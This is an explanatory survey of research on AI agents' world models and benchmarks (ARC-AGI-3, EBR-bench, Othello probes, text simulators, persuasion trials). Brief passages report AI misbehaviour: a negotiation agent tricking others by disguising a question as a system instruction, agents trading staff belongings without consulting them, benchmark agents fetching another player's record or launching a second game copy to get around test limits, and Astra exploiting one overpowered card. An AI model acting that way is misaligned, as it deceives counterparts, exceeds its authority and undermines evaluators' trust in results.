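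Markets run entirely by AI agents have the same limitation as evidence. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models traded belongings on behalf of the company's staff without consulting them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with the weaker model got worse deals and did not notice. In a negotiation contest that MIT Sloan describes, one successful agent tricked other agents into listing their offers from opening to final by disguising a question as a system instruction, which would be unlikely to work on a person.

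### Persuasion

The largest of these tests against skilled people concerns persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told participants which kind of persuader they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

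| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Shift in agreement, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | The tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
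| AI models | 6 models | Instructions to provide information | About 12.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After using it, they made more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive.

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness, whether or not the claims were accurate.

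This is unusually direct evidence for the fourth step of the argument. At human speed, the AI was about as good as very skilled people, and running at machine speed put it ahead. Its lead apparently didn't require a deeper understanding of the person it was talking to.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human effect was no longer detectable. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they wrote to, whereas a shopkeeper may have known a customer for years.

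### When people adapt

People can learn how a system behaves and change what they do in response, so acting on a model of their behaviour can make the model out of date. Suppose the shop bakes 100 loaves on Fridays, sells 80 at £2 by five o'clock and throws the rest away. Its model correctly predicts that halving the price at five would sell the other 20, raising takings from £160 to £180. But once customers notice the discount, some may wait for it. If 20 of those who used to pay £2 wait, the shop sells 60 loaves at £2 and 40 at £1, and takings fall back to £160. If 30 wait, takings fall to £150, less than before the discount.

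In the language of transition functions, other people's policy $\sigma$ is part of the environment:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\; p(s' \mid s,a,b),$$

where $b$ is what the other people do. The customers' $\sigma$ changes in response to the shop's own policy, which causes a distribution shift that no amount of data from before the price cut would have revealed.

Pluribus played at a six-player table, where its strategy was not guaranteed to be unbeatable. Its opponents kept the same aliases throughout, and the professionals could track its habits for 12 days, but its results stayed fairly steady. Brown and Sandholm note that people did learn to beat the systems that had defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, much as amateurs learned to trap KataGo. Both video games have two opposing sides, so an equilibrium strategy would have been unbeatable, but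 the systems' training methods did not guarantee one.

Cicero's record doesn't show how it would do against people who knew they were playing a machine, because its opponents could not see usernames and did not know that a particular player was one. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) points out that researchers still know little about how people respond when they bargain with an AI agent over several rounds. Knowing that they were competing with an AI barely helped the coached debaters, who could copy its method but couldn't type as fast.

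People's adaptation can also help a system. In Overcooked, people learned where an inflexible agent would walk and got out of its way, which probably raised the scores of the agents trained without a human model. The agent trained with a human model could not plan for this help, because that model did not adapt.

Carroll and colleagues suggest occasionally collecting new games with the current agent and retraining the human model on them, or keeping several models of people and choosing the one that best fits the current partner. Either would be slow in the shop, which gets new data only on Fridays. The shop could also be unpredictable, as poker players are, by cutting the price on Fridays chosen at random. Customers would have less reason to wait, but the shop would throw away more bread.

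## Experiments in which the rules or the way to win must be discovered

Pluribus and Cicero had to guess what other players would do, but their developers supplied the rules and the scoring. A new shop manager has to discover some of the rules, such as which regulars may buy on credit, and often has to work out what the owner wants.

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of learning "world model induction". A system forms hypotheses about how a new environment works, tests them by acting, and plans with those the tests don't rule out. Ying and colleagues argue that most tests of AI world models do not measure this ability, because they examine a model the system has already learned from a large dataset.

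They divide a learner's knowledge into levels. An instance model $\Omega_1$ covers one environment, like a mental map of New York. Abstract knowledge $\Omega_2$, such as basic physics, still applies after a move to another city. With just these two levels, the learner updates its instance model on new observations $e$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\Omega_1 \mid e) \propto P(e \mid \Omega_1)\,P(\Omega_1 \mid \Omega_2).$$

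The last term is how plausible a candidate model is before any evidence from the new environment. A learner with good abstract knowledge starts with few plausible candidates, so it needs few observations to choose among them. It needs even fewer if it picks actions for which the candidates predict different results, as a scientist does when designing an experiment.

Ying and colleagues propose to test this with new games whose rules the player has to discover. They want games that average people can learn but that differ in structure from existing ones, so that a system cannot reuse an old model or find a guide online. They also want the tests to measure how much experience a system needs. Because a game stops being new once developers have seen it, Ying and colleagues recommend a process that keeps generating new games.

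### Games without instructions

One of their examples was an early version of ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, is one of Ying's co-authors. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The player is given no instructions or stated goal.

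The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys and flowers. A player can rely only on knowledge that people acquire very early, for example that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. This removes much of the advantage people have in ordinary video games.

The benchmark tests four abilities, and the public game cd82 requires all of them. The player must first explore by pressing keys, one of which turns a container and another of which applies paint. The player must then model the game by combining these two observations into a rule that the container's orientation determines where the paint goes. Next, the player must set a goal by guessing that a pattern in the top left corner is something to copy. Finally, the player must plan which turns and applications of paint would reproduce the pattern, and change course if the result looks wrong.

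Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player should have learned by then. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of actions the AI system took, its score on that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game of six levels the weights run from 1 to 6, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores $6/21$, or 29 per cent. Only moves in the game count as actions. A system can think for as long as it likes between them, although ARC Prize stops it once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level.

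To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of the ten had completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes everyone who got stuck, so the baseline is harder to match than a typical tester's performance.

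### Correct observations and wrong rules

Of the four leading models tested at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.50 per cent according to the paper's April revision. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of these two models to see what went wrong. Usually the models identified the effect of an action but didn't turn it into a usable rule. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never combined the two, and it scored zero.

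The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a simulation of falling sand, and another game as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. In terms of Bayes' rule, the models' abstract knowledge made the wrong candidates look plausible, so the models wasted actions testing them.

The most instructive failure was in ka59, a game with two characters and two outlined targets. Opus 4.7 thought that a click teleported the character it controlled, when in fact there was a second character to switch to. It still completed Level 1, in 37 actions. Level 2 required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. Level 1 has a weight of 1 out of 28 in this seven-level game, so completing it at the human baseline would have scored only 3.6 per cent. Opus scored 2.04 per cent, which implies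 a baseline of about 28 actions.

Suppose a player gives the teleporting theory an 80 per cent chance and the switching theory 20 per cent. If both predict everything that happened in Level 1 equally well, winning the level should leave those chances unchanged. The player could instead click and check whether the first character has moved. Say it has not, and the chance of seeing that is 95 per cent if clicks switch characters but only 5 per cent if they teleport them, to allow for misreading the screen. The chance of the teleporting theory then falls to

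$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%.$$

One well-chosen click would have been more informative than the win. AutumnBench, another test Ying and colleagues describe, does not count a lucky win as understanding. A system first explores a small grid world without a goal. It then has to fill in a hidden part of the screen, spot an event that breaks the rules, and plan a sequence of actions.

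GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem from Opus, which committed to hypotheses too readily. GPT-5.5 often named the right idea, such as the mirrored movement in a game called ar25, but then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of acting on it, and an agent cannot plan until it commits to a hypothesis. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is somewhat weaker because its reasoning was not available from the standard test, so ARC Prize relied on a separate run that prompted it to explain itself.

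### Writing the rules as a program

An agent is less likely to hold on to a wrong rule if it has to state the rule precisely and check it. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built a system in which a language model writes its theory of the game as a Python program. It works like this:

1. The agent makes some moves and keeps a record of the screens.
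2. It writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current state and an action.
3. A separate checking program compares those predictions with every recorded screen, and the agent corrects its program until they match.
4. The agent simplifies the program, replacing special cases with general rules. Many programs can fit a few observations, and a simpler one is more likely to still work on the next level.
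5. A planner, also written by the agent, searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that completes the level.
6. Another program plays that sequence in the real game and stops as soon as a screen differs from the prediction.

The program is an explicit world model. In Lehrach and colleagues' work on code world models, the language model started with information about the game, but Rodionov's agent had to discover the rules by playing.

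With GPT-5.5, the system completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12 per cent on average. The 15 include all five games in which ARC Prize had described failures by GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. With the older GPT-5.4, it completed eight and scored 41.29 per cent.

These figures are not comparable with the official ones. The public games are easier than the private ones, and Rodionov developed the system mostly on one of them. His agents could take about 1,500 actions on each level, and a difficult game could last 48 hours. He also had no reliable comparison with an agent that lacks the program. In his early experiments simpler agents seemed to do about as well, but he discarded those results because the agents could get information from outside the game. One agent appears to have downloaded a record of someone else's play. Another appears to have started a second copy of the game to try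 out moves, which gave it a perfect simulator that it did not have to write.

Performance also varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.4 scored 100 per cent on one game where GPT-5.5 scored 57.80 per cent. Rodionov suspects that the agent often commits too early to a wrong program and keeps refining it, much as Opus 4.7 did with its theory of clicking. Checking a program against past screens cannot prevent this if those screens fit several theories. He suggests having the agent keep several competing models and choose actions that would distinguish between them.

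### GPT-6 Astra

Official scores rose quickly over the summer. ARC Prize measured 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two September scores for OpenAI's next flagship model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, which differ because of the harness, since the private games were the same.

In the Standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after each request, except for what it chooses to write down in notes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer designed. For Astra, hidden reasoning carries over between requests, and the software condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the context window.

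| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. In the Standard harness, Astra mostly did better with more effort, though for no obvious reason it scored lower at the low setting than with none. Perhaps effort mattered more there because a model that loses its reasoning has to work the game out again from its notes. Most of the shortfall in the Standard harness came from limits on what Astra could retain, since it could evidently work out the rules of nearly all the games.

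OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the higher figure to claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, critics object that this figure depends on OpenAI's own software. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface. The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter also differs from the specialised harnesses that the foundation warned about at launch. One of those harnesses had raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another.

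With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. How slowly some AI systems learn commercial video games therefore does not predict how the newest models compare with people on small puzzle games.

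Astra's notes partly show how it represented the rules. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of changes to coloured mechanisms. In other notes, it recorded the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way the player was facing. Earlier models wrote similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and compact.

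ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it execute its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat, for the guards' patrols, and for comparing its predictions with the screen. Rodionov's system has much the same parts. Because the human testers had no such tools, ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

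Astra's advantage was in the number of actions it took, but it cost far more than a person. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The testers earned roughly $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it.

How far the result extends to other unfamiliar tasks depends partly on how Astra's developers trained it. The foundation believes that models did well on its two earlier benchmarks partly because their training densely covered the kinds of puzzles in them. It cites a case where Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' code for colours although nobody had mentioned the code or the benchmark. The foundation deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes them harder to train for. But a developer could still generate thousands of other games with the same grid and keys and train a model on them.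 A high score after such training would be weaker evidence of how the model would do on a task in another format.

### A board game with rules but no strategy

The game Earthborne Rangers is a useful check because it is long, rather obscure and consists almost entirely of cards and text. The player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives over several in-game days. The research organisation Epoch AI built a test called EBR-bench from the first five days, which take an experienced person two to four hours to play. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives in those five days.

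The AI systems get the rulebook, a database of cards and a map. They have to discover which achievements count and how to play well. They play the same five days repeatedly and can take notes. Only the last few playthroughs are scored, so they can experiment in the earlier ones without lowering their score.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no sign that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro improved over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below the 20 objectives that an experienced player had achieved.

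Much of the problem was fatigue, the game's form of damage, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds in a day. Random play takes 3.5 points per round and lasts about 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round and lasted 7.7 rounds, because they often pursued objectives without first dealing with the animals and obstacles in the way. Players can read in the rulebook what fatigue does, but they have to learn how much effort avoiding it is worth.

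The models also explored very little. Epoch sorted the possible decks into 32 broad types and estimated that the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Yet in the playthroughs meant for learning, between half and all of each model's decks were of a single type. When Epoch gave the models an experienced player's advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives. So the models struggled to carry out a good strategy as well as to discover one. A later, more specific guide helped more.

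Epoch AI then collected a proper human baseline, described in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. It recruited 15 people from its developers' personal and professional networks and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. They used nearly the same text interface as the AI systems and had up to ten playthroughs, of which the last two counted. Two people dropped out early, and the best of the others achieved all 21 objectives. The group was small, its members had varied experience of games, and some already knew this one, so the results give only a rough idea of how an ordinary newcomer would do.

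### The overpowered card

In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page about one of the benchmark's developers. The card let it skip much of the game, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used the card but had not exploited its full power.

Epoch AI acknowledged that this was a legitimate way to win, and the best human player had done the same. It banned the card anyway, because it wanted to measure how well a model learns the whole game rather than whether it finds "one weird trick". It reported that after the ban, the leading models still scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best. If anything, the comparison now favours people, because their scores date from before the ban.

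Astra's discovery counts as a success on the question of whether AI can outperform people, because Astra found a strategy that earlier models had missed in a game where finding a strategy was the task. But it also shows that what counts as success for a system can differ from what counts as success for its owner. Suppose a shop's manager notices that a supplier refunds unsold bread at the full retail price, and orders a thousand loaves a day in order to return them. The accounts would look excellent, but the owner might be delighted or horrified, and the supplier would soon change the terms, as Epoch did.

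### Learning from practice

To test whether a model learns from practice, Epoch gives it ten playthroughs in one run and only two in another, then compares the better of its last two scores in each run. A high score alone wouldn't show learning, since the model may have played well from the start. In July, scores with ten playthroughs were equal to or lower than scores with two. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

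The models' networks did not change between playthroughs. The models could keep what they learned only in their notes, or in the summaries that replace old parts of a conversation when it becomes too long. This kind of learning is much narrower than what Sutton and Javed mean when they argue that an agent should never stop learning, but a system could use it in a job today.

Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark in July, praised the game but thought the set-up held the models back. It found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. It recommended that Epoch make the agents reorganise their notes regularly, warn them before the software condensed a conversation, and give them many more playthroughs. Epoch rejected the first two suggestions because it partly wants to measure how well models keep notes and cope with lost context.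 It tried 18 playthroughs and stopped when they made little difference. It accepted that EBR-bench probably doesn't show the most that models can learn.

Memory settings had large effects, which supports the auditors' point. When the software condensed conversations earlier, at 250,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These are changes of about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as large as most models' gains from practice. The flat results in July may therefore reflect poor memory as well as poor learning, as Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 does.

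Similar evidence comes from Slay the Spire 2, a card game whose runs involve hundreds of decisions. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an agent that sees a fixed set of organised notes instead of its full history. It won three games out of ten without any of these notes and six out of ten with a library of tactical rules, but with so few games the difference could easily be due to chance. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that models now win more than 90 per cent of games of the original Slay the Spire at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest.

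### Hidden rules and open domains

The main limit of the benchmark, which ARC Prize acknowledges, is that its games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". They are closed domains even though the player isn't told the rules or the goal. A player who guesses the goal correctly learns that the guess was right when the level ends. Running a shop has no such endpoint, and nobody has a complete list of the rules that govern it.

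Learning is far easier in a deterministic game, where an action always has the same effect in the same state, so a player needs to see it only once. When the effect depends on chance, as with sales of half-price bread, one trial reveals little. The fact that Astra needed few actions therefore does not show that it could learn about bread sales from fewer Fridays than a person. Earthborne Rangers is longer and more complicated than the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it also has a finished rulebook and a fixed list of objectives.

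Ying and colleagues want tests that go beyond both benchmarks, with some games whose rules and goals change during play and others in which the player has to work out what other people believe and intend. They admit that people find a game intuitive when it fits their expectations, so such a test measures how well a system adapts to human worlds, and a system might learn faster than people in other worlds. It is also hard to measure the quality of a system's model separately from its success at the task.

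Epoch could use its banned card for a test of the first kind by banning it after the fifth playthrough instead of before the first. A system that had learned only the trick would then have to start again, while one that had also learned to manage fatigue and choose its routes would lose much less.

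## Whether language models hold a usable model of their domain

A good score in Earthborne Rangers can come from a single trick or from knowledge of the whole game, and researchers have been trying to make the same distinction inside language models. A network that learns to continue sequences might only memorise which items tend to follow which, or it might work out what produced the sequences and so have a model it could apply to new tasks. The proof by Richens and colleagues doesn't show which of these a particular network has done, because it covers only agents that already succeed at a wide range of goals.

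### A board inside a network

The best-known of these tests uses Othello, a board game on an 8-by-8 grid. A player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network only on lists of moves, without the board, the rules or any reward for winning. Its only task was to produce a legal next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it produced an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

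There are far too many possible games for the network to memorise. As a further check, the researchers removed every game with one particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and retrained the network. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers used a probe to find out whether the network kept track of the board. The probe is a second, simpler network, trained to predict whether each square is empty, black or white from the numbers inside the first network after a series of moves. If it succeeds on games it hasn't seen, the first network must contain that information. A probe that always answered "empty" would misclassify 47 per cent of squares. The trained probe did better than this even on an untrained copy of the network, misclassifying 26 per cent, because random connections preserve some information about the moves. On the trained network, it misclassified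 only 1.7 per cent at the best layer.

A linear probe, which can only weight the numbers and add them up, did much worse and was wrong about at least a fifth of the squares. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), reported linear representations of the board, so the linear probe's poor result may be due more to how the researchers looked for the board than to how the network stored it.

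Information can sit in a network without affecting what it does. Li and colleagues therefore altered the encoded board and watched the moves:

1. They ran the network on part of a game and used the probe to read off the board.
2. They adjusted the network's internal numbers, a little at a time, until the probe reported the same board with one disc changed from white to black.
3. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also draw on the original moves and would partly undo the change.
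4. They checked whether the network's next moves were legal on the real board or on the altered one.

In at least some situations, the moves followed the altered board, which is good evidence that the network used its encoding of the board to choose moves.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned to play and to encode the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The result therefore extends beyond one small network, although these models are now several generations old and each first had to learn Othello from lists of moves.

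### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a domain in which a network can be right almost all the time and still be badly wrong about the world. They converted records of Manhattan taxi rides into turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections, joined by 9,846 stretches of street. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next direction.

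The networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly 100 per cent of their predicted turns were possible, and they usually found the shortest route. Their internal numbers appeared to encode where the taxi was. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the predictions looked very little like Manhattan. Some streets ran in physically impossible directions, and others passed over neighbouring streets. When the researchers introduced detours, the networks' route planning broke down.

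A language model can give valid turns nearly every time even if its map is wrong. Vafa and colleagues explain this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, names a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is hardly ever full.

The researchers' own tests cover sequences of moves, not just the next one. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner, with the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes end at different corners, some continuation must be possible from one and not from the other, though it may be several turns long. The researchers list the shortest continuations of this kind and measure the network's recall, which is the share it gets right. The random Connect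 Four player has a recall of zero.

The taxi and Othello findings are compatible. A network can track the current state accurately and still have a poor transition function, as a driver can know which corner he is on but be wrong about the streets that leave it. A probe for the current state would not detect this error. Vafa and colleagues also found incoherent models of Othello and logic puzzles in networks that passed the older tests.

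Vafa and other colleagues then asked whether a network could discover a law of nature. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained one on the paths of planets, which it learned to predict accurately. They gave it a small amount of information about a related quantity, the force on each planet, and looked at how it filled in the rest. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

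$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

so doubling the distance $r$ cuts the force to a quarter. A network that had absorbed this law should extrapolate in line with it. The forces this one predicted fitted a nonsensical formula instead.

A model without the law can still be good enough to predict where Mars will be next week. For that purpose, it can be what Grimm and colleagues call value equivalent to the true model. The missing law starts to matter when the task changes. Networks that did better on tests of this type also did better when researchers trained them further on new tasks that depended on the same underlying model.

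Both of these failures occurred in networks trained on only one kind of data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which looks for the cause in the assumptions built into a network's design, reports that the orbit network was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data. Current language models are far larger and have also been trained on physics textbooks and descriptions of Manhattan. They might pass these tests, or fail them for other reasons. The results are therefore a reason not to treat accurate prediction as proof of a usable model, but they are only weak evidence about the language models now in use.

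### Language models as simulators

Researchers can also use a language model to simulate an environment. Given the history so far and an action, the model predicts what happens next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in several text-based environments in *From Word to World*. They recorded tens of thousands of attempts by a GPT-4o agent in each environment, then trained two small open models on the recordings. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real result exactly. The table compares the results for one of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, with the best score of any general model shown only three examples.

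| Environment | Best general model, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science laboratory (SciWorld) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Puzzle stories (TextWorld) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The TextWorld figure is a lower bound, because there are several ways to describe the same situation and only one counts as a match. In a fifth test, predicting the output of software tools, no general model matched any result exactly, while the trained models matched about 49 per cent.

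To calculate the consistency ratio, Li and colleagues had an agent attempt a task inside the simulation, then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means the replayed actions succeeded as often as the agent did when working there directly.

The shop's low ratio comes mostly from agents failing in the simulation at tasks they could have completed in the real shop, rather than from plans that work in the simulation and then fail in reality. Averaged over seven agents, the success rate was 30.2 per cent in the real shop, 21.8 per cent in the simulated one, and 20.1 per cent when the simulated actions were replayed in the real shop. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) illustrates how this can happen with a predicted page that reproduces nearly everything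 on the real one but leaves out the product the customer wants. It proposes judging a simulator by whether the agent makes the same decision as it would in the real environment, an idea similar to value equivalence.

A model can't learn what the shop has in stock today by training on old pages. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. This is encouraging for practical use, because one real observation made up for most of what the model couldn't know.

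The amount of experience a simulator needed varied between environments. Accuracy in the household, laboratory and puzzle worlds levelled off at about 20,000 recorded attempts. In the shop it kept rising until about 70,000, and for software tools it was still rising at 160,000. The variety of the recordings also mattered. A laboratory simulator trained only on GPT-4o's attempts had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which got into situations that GPT-4o had avoided. Training on the same number of recordings from four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio to 0.81 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.87 to 0.75.

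### Keeping a world running

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could keep a world running after the point where a household task, such as putting a cup in the right place, would end. In the maintenance part of the test, the model receives a story in instalments and must update an explicit record of the world. For example, if a courier's card opens a gate, the record must show the card being handed to the guard before the gate opens.

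The eight models completed between 69 and 81 per cent of the required items. They got causes, timing and order right less often, with scores from 51 to 74 per cent. Qwen-3.8-Max scored highest on both measures. The models did worse when they had to build more of the world themselves, satisfying on average 68 per cent of the causal requirements when they received all the objects and rules, but 36 per cent when they received only a map.

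In the prediction part, a program computes exactly what will happen, and the model must name each detail that changes and its new value. Scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed changes and invented ones. The models scored between 0.24 and 0.72 when the rules were written out, and between 0.03 and 0.15 when they had only a loose description of the rules.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely on written rules instead of mastering the world's dynamics. That seems too harsh, because the loose descriptions leave out details needed for exact answers. If a description mentions that bread goes stale but not how fast, nobody can calculate how many loaves will be stale by noon. The models did better at predicting which rules would apply, scoring 0.28 to 0.50. The results cover only AI systems, and a comparison with people would help show how much of the shortfall is due to the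 models.

Without feedback, the models' scores under the loose description fell from 0.27 at the start of a run to 0.04 at the end. When the models chose actions and saw the true result of each, scores fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. Yet no model scored above 0.23 when it had to predict the world 48 time units ahead. The models were much better at tracking a world with feedback than at predicting it far ahead. The eight models tested included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

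### Practising inside a model

An imperfect simulator can still be a useful place to practise. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained language models to simulate search engines, command lines, phone apps and other software, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100 for the quality of its simulations, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Such a small lead means little, because the team built the benchmark itself and another language model did the marking. Every model did worst at simulating web searches, where the best score was 37.8.

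The team then trained agents inside the simulations and tested them on real software. The agents improved more when the team gave the simulator the hidden state of the environment and instructions on which errors to inject. On Tool Decathlon, a test that spans 32 applications, training in the plain simulation lowered the score slightly, from 32.4 to 31.5, while training with the added information raised it to 36.1. On MCPMark, a second test of tool use, the score rose from 21.5 to 24.6 with the plain simulation and to 33.8 with the added information.

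To train agents to search the web, the team invented worlds, such as a 2029 smartphone market with fictional phones, so that agents couldn't answer from memory. An agent that practised in these worlds improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on a test with real searches, while one that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6. The team had designed the fictional search results to withhold full answers, which forced the agent to open the pages and read them. The agent with the live engine learned to skip that step. Some of the advantage therefore came from the design of the exercises, which doesn't depend on how accurate the simulation is.

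The most interesting experiment for the third step of the argument, that acting well requires a model of the domain, used no separate simulator. The team trained a language model only to predict what an environment would do next, without letting it act. Its score on a set of command-line tasks then rose from 33.3 to 39.6. The outcomes it predicted while reasoning about those tasks were right 78.3 per cent of the time, up from 69.9. Prediction and action improved together, but the training may also have improved the model's reasoning in other ways.

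### Planning with a model

The fourth step of the argument assumes that a machine can also use its model to search through alternatives before it acts. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes WebDreamer, a system that does this on websites. A language model predicts the result of each promising click, and the system takes the one that seems to bring it closest to its goal. On three benchmarks, WebDreamer did substantially better than agents that only react to each page. It was also competitive with a search that tries out clicks on the real site, and four to five times more efficient. Searching on a real site is often impractical because a program can't always undo what it has done, such as buying something.

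Li and colleagues tested that case in their online shop. Before paying, an agent could use the simulator to predict whether the purchase would satisfy the customer, and keep looking if not. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent, but GPT-5's rose only from 51.0 to 53.3. With up to 50 checks, the gains shrank to 7.9 and 0.5 points. Many simulated purchases in a row apparently changed how the agents behaved and led them into situations where the simulator was less accurate.

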